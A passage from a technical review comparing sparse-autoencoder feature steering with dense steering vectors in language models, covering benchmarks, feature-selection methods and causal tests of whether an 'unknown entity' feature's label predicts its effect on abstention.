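For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on texts that contain the concept. ReFT-r1 learns jointly from labelled examples to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

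In AxBench, the mean-difference vector beat the SAE feature by 0.131 at layer 20 but by only 0.018 at layer 31. Both did much worse than fine-tuning, and prompting did best. These results are therefore better evidence that simple steering is weak than that sparse steering is much weaker than dense steering.

The benchmark also treats the two kinds of direction differently. To train the other methods, Wu and colleagues had a language model write answers with and without the concept, so they could fit the mean-difference vector to the label. The SAE feature existed before anyone labelled it, and its label describes the texts that activate it. A feature that steers strongly towards something its label doesn't mention gets a low score. This is unfair to SAEs as a test of steering strength, but it suits the argument from auditability quite well, because a reviewer would also rely on the label.

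### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that SAEs scored badly partly because researchers steered with the wrong features. It distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which push the model towards particular words.

To tell them apart, they pass a feature's direction through the model's output matrix and list the 20 tokens it favours most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. They then compute

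P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

Feature 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a story. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, which fits the tokens the feature promotes.

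Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. About 60 per cent had output scores below 0.01. With these removed, steering with the remaining features produced text containing noticeably more of the tokens those features promote.

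The researchers then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B. When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, the averages were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. These are roughly three times Wu and colleagues' SAE scores, and the layer 31 result is higher than ReFT-r1's.

Filtering explains only part of the increase. Without any filter, Arad and colleagues obtained scores of 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the original 0.191 and 0.140. They had sampled different instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Filtering raised their scores by a further 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. They took the scores for mean-difference vectors and the other methods from Wu and colleagues' paper, so some of the advantage over those methods may come from the change of judge.

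The filter also removes concepts from the SAE average when their features have low output scores, but the averages for the other methods still include those concepts. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance can't switch to another concept if the feature for that one scores low. The result shows that some features steer well and that a quick test can find them, but not that every concept has such a feature.

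Filtering by output score could also exclude features that are useful for reducing hallucination. The score is higher for features that directly promote words, but Ferrando and colleagues' experiments suggest that steering with the unknown-entity feature works partly by blocking the recall of facts. A neutral prompt with no name in it gives such a feature nothing to block. Feature 11898, which raised abstention so much, is at layer 15 of 26, in the middle part of the model, where Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores. A researcher who filtered by output score might therefore have discarded it.

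Liu and colleagues found a related problem. Across several steering methods and tasks, using only the features whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour gave suboptimal results. They link this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. Features that resembled the direction of a linear probe steered about as well as one another, so adding more of them could improve the edit. If one concept is spread over many features, a single feature will steer weakly even when its label is right, and recovering the lost strength requires adding more features to the edit.

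### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the AxBench ratings but replaced the labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, through Gemma 2 9B and recorded how often each SAE feature fired in each post. A feature predicts a tag if it fires on more than a chosen share of the post's tokens. The researchers scored every feature against every tag with a version of the F1 score:

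F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts a tag the post does not have, and FN the number where it misses the tag. The constant c corrects for how common the tag is. At the setting they used, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss if the tag appears on 1 per cent of posts. This favours features that fire heavily on posts mainly about the subject.

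Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Features labelled this way steered much better than Wu and colleagues had reported. On several forums they matched the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings at layer 32 on seven of the forums, and the method also worked at layer 17, which they had held out from tuning.

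The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Neuronpedia labels | Tags written by users |
| Features | Those behind the labels | Best matches to the tags |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | Adds the feature's direction | Clamps the feature |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Choice of strength | Five instructions to choose, five to test | Repeated cross-validation on all 20 |

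Jørgensen and Hansen also say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, and present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain the higher scores. Having more instructions to choose from may have helped a little.

The range of strengths tested can matter too. *Look Before You Steer* reports tests at coefficients of up to 20, a range extended to catch features that did not respond to lower coefficients. Even 20 was too weak for 46 per cent of the features at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.7 per cent at layer 20. A benchmark with a narrower range would count many of these features as failures.

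The new concepts are probably also easier. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler to write about than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA or fit mean-difference vectors for the tags, so the comparison with LoRA uses SAE scores on easy concepts and LoRA scores on harder ones. LoRA might well have scored higher on the tags too.

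Two of their checks suggest that easier concepts are not the whole explanation. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting was clear with the Neuronpedia labels but mostly closed with the new ones. The researchers also compared their selected features with random ones using the original Neuronpedia labels, and the selected features still steered better. So choosing features by how closely they match a human category does seem to find better steering features.

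The judge may have marked some of these edits too harshly. One feature, labelled "ornitology", made the model describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, yet the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the results showed no clear evidence of a bias towards any steering method.

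The method did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with a public set of SAEs for that model. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production. Like Arad and colleagues, they leave open whether the method would work for a hallucination edit. They started with a large collection of features and tags and kept the pairs that matched best, whereas a developer starts with one required behaviour, which may not have a good match.

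### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

Wang and colleagues asked whether interpretability and steering performance are correlated. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 9B. Each set of 30 covered five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity, ranging from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. Every SAE had around 16,000 features.

For each SAE, the researchers averaged the interpretability scores of 100 features. A language model wrote a description of each feature from 15 short passages, then used it to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. Ten of the 14 were random, so a model that never predicted activation could score about 71 per cent if the feature was silent on all ten. This limited how much the scores could vary. The researchers then measured steering on the same 100 features with AxBench, using the automatic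 descriptions as the concepts.

They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank coefficient, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and τ was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

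This positive relationship is evidence against an inherent trade-off between interpretability and steering, at least among SAEs, because such a trade-off should make the relationship negative. But the relationship is weak enough that the more interpretable of two SAEs would often be the worse one for steering. The study compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so it provides no direct evidence about dense vectors.

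The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (τ = 0.54) and slightly negative in those with about 520 active features (τ = −0.22). Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and chance could easily produce the negative one. The relationship also varied with SAE design, with τ at 0.42 for JumpReLU and −0.20 for Gated.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the features that steer best. Their test amplifies a feature tenfold on another neutral prompt and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

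ΔC = log p_before − log p_after

Here p is the probability of the most likely token. The test selects features that produce large changes in either direction, regardless of the label or which token is most likely.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

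The improvement over selection by output score is 41, 37 and 13 per cent on the three models. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several subsets for each SAE, some with only a few features, and kept the one that steered best.

They then reported that the correlation with interpretability disappeared (τ = −0.069) and concluded that the gap between interpretability and steering widens among the most effective features. The calculation doesn't quite support this, because it uses the average interpretability of a whole SAE rather than that of the selected features, and compares it with the percentage by which selection improved that SAE's steering score.

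A percentage gain also depends on the starting score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100 per cent instead of 150. Interpretability can therefore have almost no correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final score. Wang and colleagues' result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection. It remains open whether the best steering features are less interpretable than others.

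Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest a closer link between interpretability and steering. When they dropped the output score and selected features only by their match to the tags, steering performance fell modestly. They also found that both sparse and less sparse dictionaries could steer, so the pattern Wang and colleagues saw across sparsity levels may not apply to well-labelled features.

The difference may come from how each study defines "interpretable". One of Wang and colleagues' automatic descriptions reads "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts". A model could use this description to predict some activations, but it would be hard to write a text that expresses it. A tag like "baseball" names a subject that people already recognise. Also, one study compares whole dictionaries while the other compares individual features, and an average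 over 100 features can hide a few that are both clear and effective.

### Mixing features with dense vectors

Some methods use the SAE to improve a dense vector instead of replacing it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from the idea that a mean-difference vector picks up irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples. Their method, SDCV, scores each feature by the gap between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances within them. It then multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, reconstructs every example, adds back the reconstruction error, and recomputes the mean difference.

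Because the decoder is linear, the result has a simple form. In the notation used earlier for mean-difference vectors, the new vector is

w′ = w + (m − 1)(the sum of Δᵢdᵢ over the k chosen features)

The original dense vector w is still there in full. The method strengthens the chosen features within it and removes nothing.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SDCV raised the success rate of mean-difference steering on all six concepts tested, which included sycophancy and political speech but not hallucination. The gains ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and three of them were 6 points, a difference of three answers out of 50 prompts per concept. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five of m, which gave their method more chances than the plain vector to do well by luck, unless they chose the settings on separate prompts. Amplifying the features outside the chosen set generally made steering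 worse, which supports their explanation that those features add noise.

A reviewer would learn little from the list of strengthened features in some of these edits. k ranged from 50 to 50,000, in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Even when k is 50, the list describes only the change to the dense vector. SAE-RSV has the same problem because it keeps three times the original vector.

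*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) restricts the whole steering vector to a small set of features. The method first selects the 128 features whose activations best separate two sets of labelled examples. It then trains 50 linear classifiers on these features, averages their weights, and keeps only as many of the features with the largest average weights as it needs for the best separation. Finally, it trains the strengths of the remaining features to move activations towards the target examples and away from the contrasting ones, with penalties for poor text and large weights.

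One of their tasks was to steer models from factual statements to hallucinated ones. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o-mini judged to show the target behaviour, so a higher score means more false content, as in the earlier Llama 3 8B experiment. Inference-time intervention is another dense steering method.

| Model | Mean-difference vector (%) | Inference-time intervention (%) | SAE-SSV (%) |
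|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 31.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.6 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.8 | 21.4 | 27.2 |

The sparse edit beat the mean-difference vector by 5 to 7 points on all three models. It also damaged the text less. On Llama, the entropy of the output, which falls as text becomes more repetitive, dropped by 0.24 with SAE-SSV and 1.10 with the mean-difference vector. These results are evidence against premise 1, and they come from text models, where earlier comparisons had been less favourable to sparse edits. But they concern producing false statements, and an edit that does this well may not be equally good at preventing them.

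SAE-SSV also has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to sparsity. He et al. trained its weights with a penalty for poor text, while a mean-difference vector is a plain average. A dense vector trained with the same objective could reach any direction available to the sparse one, so it might do as well or better. The experiment does show that an edit confined to at most 128 features can beat common dense methods, which is probably what a developer choosing between existing methods most wants to know.

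*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also builds the whole vector from a limited list of features. The method compares how often each feature fires on ordinary examples and on examples of the target behaviour. It then adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever should bring the two firing patterns closest together. To estimate an edit's effect, it converts the proposed change into an activation vector and passes it back through the SAE's encoder, so that the estimate includes the other features the edit would disturb. A separate limit excludes features that would push the text too far from normal language.

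Morise tested the method by making models ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or evidence. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors built from 100 features did better than Morise's own version of SDCV on most of the seven kinds, and better than prompting on five. The main comparison did not include a plain mean-difference vector, but it suggests that good performance does not always require keeping the original dense vector.

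These methods would leave a reviewer with very different records.

| Edit | Features in the record | Part of the edit the record does not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1 | None |
| SAE-SSV | At most 128 | The reconstruction error, which the edit removes |
| Morise's vectors on Gemma 2 9B | 100 | None |
| SDCV on Llama 3.1 8B | 50 to 50,000 | The original mean-difference vector |

The entry for SAE-SSV reflects how He and colleagues apply the edit, replacing the model's activation with the decoded features without adding the reconstruction error back.

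A complete list of features can still be hard to understand. The algorithms behind SAE-SSV and Morise's vectors choose features by their statistics and give each a positive or negative weight. A reviewer of a 100-feature edit would have to work out what 100 labels mean together. Morise considers it unrealistic to interpret all of an SAE's features and doubts that putting human interpretability first is the best way to design a steering vector.

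### Reading a finished dense vector

A developer could also steer with the dense vector and use an SAE only to explain it. The obvious way is to pass the vector through the encoder and read off the active features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, give two reasons why this produces misleading results.

One reason is that a steering vector w differs from the activations the SAE was trained on. Subtracting one average from another cancels everything the two sets of examples share, and usually leaves a much shorter vector. The encoder computes σ(W_enc w + b_enc), so when w is short, the fixed bias b_enc has an unusually large influence on which features appear. Doubling w doubles W_enc w but not the bias, so the same direction can produce a different list of features at a different length. Since an operator can apply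 the vector at any strength, no particular length is the right one to encode.

The other reason is that an SAE's feature activations cannot be negative, but a steering vector may work partly by reducing features. Suppose a known-entity feature has an average activation of 6 on questions the model can answer and 1 on questions it cannot. A vector pointing towards abstention then contains −5 times that feature's direction. The encoder can't output −5, so it outputs zero, and the reviewer doesn't learn that the edit suppresses the feature. The encoder may also activate an unrelated feature that happens to point the opposite way, giving the reviewer a label that has little to do with the edit.

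Both problems go away if the developer encodes the examples before averaging them. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences between the average feature activations can be negative. He et al. start from these differences when they build their vectors, and they are the values Δᵢ in the decomposition from the first section.

That decomposition is exact, so a developer can list the features in any mean-difference vector, with their signs, and report how much of the vector remains in the error term Δe. The list can be very long, since different examples activate different features, many with a small average difference. Another SAE would also give a different list, because an SAE has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same vector can equal many different weighted sums of features.

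A large Δᵢ does not mean that the feature causes the steering effect either. It may only reflect an accidental difference between the examples, as with the punctuation features that SAE-RSV rejected. To find out which terms matter, the developer would have to remove them from the vector and steer again. SAE-targeted steering (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) instead learns how edits change feature activations.

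Even so, the decomposition weakens premise 5, that a dense vector cannot offer what a named feature offers. A developer could steer with the mean-difference vector and give the reviewer its 20 largest terms, their labels and the size of everything omitted. The reviewer would then know which features most distinguish the two sets of examples. A single sparse feature's label is shorter, but it too is based on the texts where the feature was active before anyone steered with it.

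## Whether a feature's label says what steering it does

Feature 11898 in Gemma 2 2B has the label "unknown entity", and adding its direction makes the model abstain more often. This doesn't show that the model itself relies on the feature when a name is unfamiliar, or that steering only strengthens a signal already in use. If both were true, a reviewer could use the label to predict how the steered model would respond to untested questions. It should treat every name as unfamiliar and otherwise behave as usual.

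Che and Li break this inference into four claims and test them separately.

| Claim | What it means for the unknown-entity feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature is more active on names the model has no facts about | Compare known and unknown names |
| Control | Changing the feature changes how often the model abstains | Steer, and compare the strength with the natural range |
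| Sufficiency | The feature's ordinary value on an unknown name is enough to cause abstention | Installation |
| Use | The model's abstention on unknown names depends on the feature | Removal and rescue |

A label based on the texts that activate a feature is evidence of association only. Premise 2, that a reviewer can learn from a label what the edit does, requires evidence of at least control. Sufficiency and use matter when the reviewer wants to apply the label to untested situations.

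### Inside and outside the natural range

Both of the weaker claims hold for this feature. On 800 held-out entities it had an AUROC of 0.745, and a matching known-entity feature at layer 13 scored 0.874. The published edit raised the abstention rate from 33 to 79 per cent, and the added abstentions also fit the label. Out of 400 responses, those rejecting the entity or the premise rose from 43 to 105, and those expressing uncertainty rose from 52 to 116.

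The steered rate would have been 92 per cent under the phrase-matching rule that Ferrando and colleagues used. The difference probably comes from responses that contain a disclaimer but still give an answer, which Che and Li did not count as abstention.

They then varied how far the edit pushed the feature. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, they tested two fixed values for the feature at the last token of the name and left all other tokens alone. One value, 15.5, was near the top of the natural range, since only about 5 per cent of unedited readings in an earlier sample were higher. The other, 117.8, is what the published edit typically produces. The highest unedited reading on the 400 questions was 31.7.

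| Feature's value at the last token of the name | Abstentions out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 | 37.0% |
| 15.5 | 154 | 38.5% |
| 117.8 | 196 | 49.0% |

The edit within the natural range changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), so it may have had no effect. The larger edit added 12 points.

Che and Li suggest that an edit of the published size can work through later computations that ordinary changes in the feature never trigger. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that abstention rises in proportion to the size of the edit. Raising the reading from 4.8 to 15.5 takes about 38 units along the feature's direction, while raising it to 117.8 takes about 397. If abstention rose proportionally, the smaller edit would add about 1.1 points, close to the observed result. The experiment therefore does not show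 that large edits work differently from small ones, but it does suggest that ordinary changes in the feature at this token are too small to explain much of the model's behaviour.

The choice of tokens also matters. The published edit reaches the same high value at the name but also changes every later token in the prompt, and it raised abstention by 46 points, compared with 12 for the edit at the name alone. Writing natural-range values at all of those tokens might have had more effect than writing one at the name.

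A control experiment shows that the method can detect an effect at natural values. Che and Li built a dense refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. At a single token, they set the activation's component along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts. Refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

The known-entity feature failed a similar test. Gemma 2 2B answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Whatever improves the answer is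 present in the vector at that token, but this feature carries little or none of it.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To test sufficiency and use, Che and Li paired each question about a known entity, K, with a question of the same type about an unknown entity, U. Let z_K and z_U be the feature's natural values on the two questions. Let Y(Q, z) be the share of responses that abstain when the model reads questions of type Q with the feature set to z. The natural contrast is

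Δ = Y(U, z_U) − Y(K, z_K)

Installation copies the value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question, and removal copies it the other way. Each score is a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(K, z_U) − Y(K, z_K)] / Δ

removal = [Y(U, z_U) − Y(U, z_K)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means that installing the feature's value is enough to make the model abstain on known entities as often as it does on unknown ones. A removal score of 1 means that removing the value lowers abstention on unknown entities to the rate for known ones.

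Rescue tests whether an effect from an earlier layer passes through the feature. The researchers edit the earlier layer so that abstention on unknown entities falls to Y_edit. They keep that edit in place, restore the feature's natural value at the later layer, and measure the new rate, Y_restored:

rescue = (Y_restored − Y_edit) / (Y(U, z_U) − Y_edit)

The same tests work for a dense direction, with z as the activation's component along it. Che and Li applied them to their mean-difference direction in Gemma 2 2B and to a matching one in Llama 3.1 8B. In 400 pairs, Llama abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. Installation raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, for a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities only from 299 to 287, for a score of 12/179, or 0.07. An edit at layer 12 lowered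 abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction's value at layer 15 brought them back to 262, for a rescue score of 13/50, or 0.26.

| What the researchers set | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Mean-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
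| Mean-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The low scores for the two entity features are imprecise. Gemma's natural contrast was 41 responses in 148 pairs, so an installation score of 0.12 represents a net change of five responses. The confidence interval for that score runs from −0.10 to 0.34. The unknown-entity feature probably doesn't account for most of the contrast, but it could account for a fifth of it.

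A low removal score can also understate how much the model uses a feature. If other tokens or layers hold the same information, the model can keep abstaining after an edit removes one copy. Setting the control experiment's refusal direction to its answer-prompt average at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while erasing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. This may be why Ferrando and colleagues saw refusals fall sharply when they blocked the unknown-entity direction throughout the network, although removing the feature's value at one token had so little effect.

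The grammar features show that SAE features can pass all three tests. Marks and colleagues had annotated these features in Pythia 70M, a very small language model, as mediating the choice between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li treated 147 of them, at six points in the network, as a single unit. They scored how strongly the model preferred the singular verb on 232 pairs of singular and plural prompts built from new nouns. The average score was −3.2 for plural prompts and 4.1 for singular prompts. Setting the features to their values from the singular prompts raised the plural prompts' average to 3.7. Random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates changed the score by at most 0.65.

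So the weak results for the entity features do not come from a flaw shared by every SAE. But the successful case took 147 features to cover one grammatical rule in a tiny model, and earlier researchers had already tied those features to the behaviour. It is weak evidence that someone could read one label and predict how a larger model will answer.

The grammar results also depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the network. Their main method adds each feature's direction in proportion to the requested change. Because the features overlap, the encoder reads back slightly different values from the ones requested. A corrected method made the encoder read back almost exactly the requested values, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can be more accurate in the SAE's terms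 and still be a worse copy of the natural state. An edit record that lists only features and values doesn't show how the values were written in.

### A correct label and a misleading one

"Unknown entity" is a fair description of what feature 11898 detects, but it misleads a reviewer who takes it to mean that the edit recreates the model's ordinary state when it processes an unfamiliar name. Giving known names the feature's ordinary unknown-name value changed very little. The edit that works pushes the feature to almost four times its highest natural value, and the texts that activate the unedited feature can't be used to predict what happens at that level.

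Mean-difference vectors have the same problem. Che and Li built one for Llama and one for Gemma from known and unknown entities, both at layer 15 and the last token of the name, so the same description would fit both. But the Llama direction was nearly sufficient and hardly used, while the Gemma direction was used to a greater degree than it was sufficient. A reviewer who knew only how the vectors were made could not have predicted this difference.

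Galeone and colleagues found a related problem with dense detectors in Gemma 2 2B. Two of their directions each separated invented entities from real ones almost perfectly, but had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. Many directions can therefore be described as detectors of the same thing, and they need not have the same effect when added to the model's activations.

Some dense directions can both detect a behaviour and change it. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in the markup used to display code. Galeone and colleagues took the output-matrix row for an opening brace and subtracted the row for the code marker. This direction detected which format the model was about to use, and adding it removed the markup from every response while leaving all the answers correct. The edit was only 0.6 per cent of the activation's length. The description "opening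 brace instead of code marker" predicts the effect because they built the direction from the output tokens it was meant to change.

Someone defending sparse steering could reply that premise 2 requires only predictable control over the model's behavior. A drug can lower blood pressure predictably without copying the way the body does it, and an edit could reduce false answers without using the model's normal mechanism. This reply works well where researchers have already tested the edit at the relevant strength and on the relevant kind of question, but the reviewer is then relying on the test results. The label would add to those results if it supported predictions about untested cases, but the weak evidence for sufficiency and use makes those predictions hard to trust.

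### When a stronger edit has a different effect

Developers often check a label by steering with the feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of strengths and found that a label could describe the effect of steering at one strength but not at another. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active in passages such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it while asking the model about its own nature, and collected 96 responses at each strength.

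| Units added along the feature's direction | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers much rarer, although a reviewer would expect from the label that it would produce more of them, or at least as many. At +500, the model began to write about the nature of thought like a philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 responses at that setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the drop in disclaimers may reflect general damage to the model's output.

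In a cleaner example from Gemma 2 2B, subtracting 200 units of a feature with a similar label lowered the share of responses with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent. But it also raised the share written as a collective "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. By the researchers' measures, the text was about as varied and coherent as unsteered text. A reviewer could have predicted the drop in disclaimers from the label, but not the change of voice.

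These are isolated cases. Another Qwen feature, labelled "humans creating art", had an almost steady effect across the same range of strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened their 50 highest-ranked features and found no further coherent switch. The screen could easily have missed some, because the text was often already degraded at the strengths where the style changed.

Labels for individual features may also fail to predict what happens when several are steered together. The same researchers subtracted three Qwen features at once, labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at the same strength left ordinary tasks intact. With all three subtracted, some recipes and instructions kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients or steps. This happened in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400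 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. Five other trios of features, matched for size and overlap, never produced this pattern, although they did other damage. The three labels give no reason to expect this effect. This matters for hallucination because the sparse edits that performed best used many features at once.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports evidence on the other side, from a driving system rather than a language model. It changed a traffic light from green to red, or added a stop sign or a pedestrian to the scene, and selected the features that responded most to each change. It then amplified those features and measured braking. Features that responded more strongly to the hazards also tended to increase braking more. This may be because braking is a simple output closely tied to the hazards in the image.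 The decision whether to answer a factual question, by comparison, depends on more than the presence of an unfamiliar name.

### Features that predict wrong answers

A developer looking for a hallucination feature often starts with the features that best predict errors. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) tested whether such features also correct errors, using two small Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets, including one of common misconceptions and one of medical questions. Multiple choice lets researchers measure the margin, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one.

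Classifiers trained on the SAE's features could predict errors fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.715 at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then looked for features that might predict errors for superficial reasons. They gave each feature four scores, for how far its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or text of the question. They turned each score into a percentile among the features tested and kept the highest:

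risk = max(q_letter, q_template, q_order, q_text)

A feature failed if its risk was above 0.80. Further selection left 55 features for steering. The researchers set each one to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

When edits targeted the question or the answer options, 0.189 per cent of those applied to initially wrong answers corrected them, compared with 0.058 per cent for random active features. The difference is statistically significant, so the selected features had some influence. But about 41,000 edits corrected 35 wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

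The effects were also hard to predict. The change in the margin grew steadily with steering strength in only about half of the feature-prompt pairs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no stable direction of effect when they reworded the prompt or reordered the answers without changing the meaning. A reviewer could not tell whether the edit helps from a label such as "associated with wrong answers", even though the label would be true of these features.

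Nourbakhsh and colleagues also examined features chosen by a method adapted from *HalluSAE* (2026), which aims to detect hallucinations before the model finishes its response. *HalluSAE* locates the layers where hallucination seems to emerge, selects features that contribute to the wrong output, and trains linear probes on them. They skipped the layer search and used the layers they had already analysed. Of the 711 features the adapted method relied on, 679 (95.5 per cent) failed the risk test in every setting where the method had selected them.

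Many features must fail this test, because the risk score takes the highest of four percentiles. If the percentiles were independent, a randomly chosen feature would fail with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the score relative and warn against reading it as a probability of contamination. The adapted HalluSAE features still look unusually sensitive to format or topic, but the result doesn't mean that 95.5 per cent of them detect only those things.

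Steering with these features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, several times as far as steering with the other features at the same token. Yet 3,650 edits corrected five answers and made nine correct ones wrong. The original method is for detection, and the adapted version did predict errors, so the poor steering results don't mean it failed at its intended task. As with Vicentino's entity features, good detection did not imply effective steering.

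### Tests that can falsify a label

A feature may not even track the concept its label names. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, collected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature into passages without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. Those features may be responding to words that often occur in reasoning, such as connectives, rather than to reasoning itself.

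For the remaining features, a language model searched for counterexamples. It found texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate it. In a small test, steering changed benchmark results very little. The same procedure would suit a hallucination feature. A reviewer could insert phrases typical of obscure names into questions about famous people, or rephrase questions about invented people, and check whether "unknown entity" still describes when the feature activates.

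Such tests are needed partly because a label can score well even when its feature represents nothing the model has learned. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the automatically generated labels still scored highly at predicting which texts would activate their features. A random network responds differently to different words, so its features can activate predictably.

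### Whether another dictionary would have the same features

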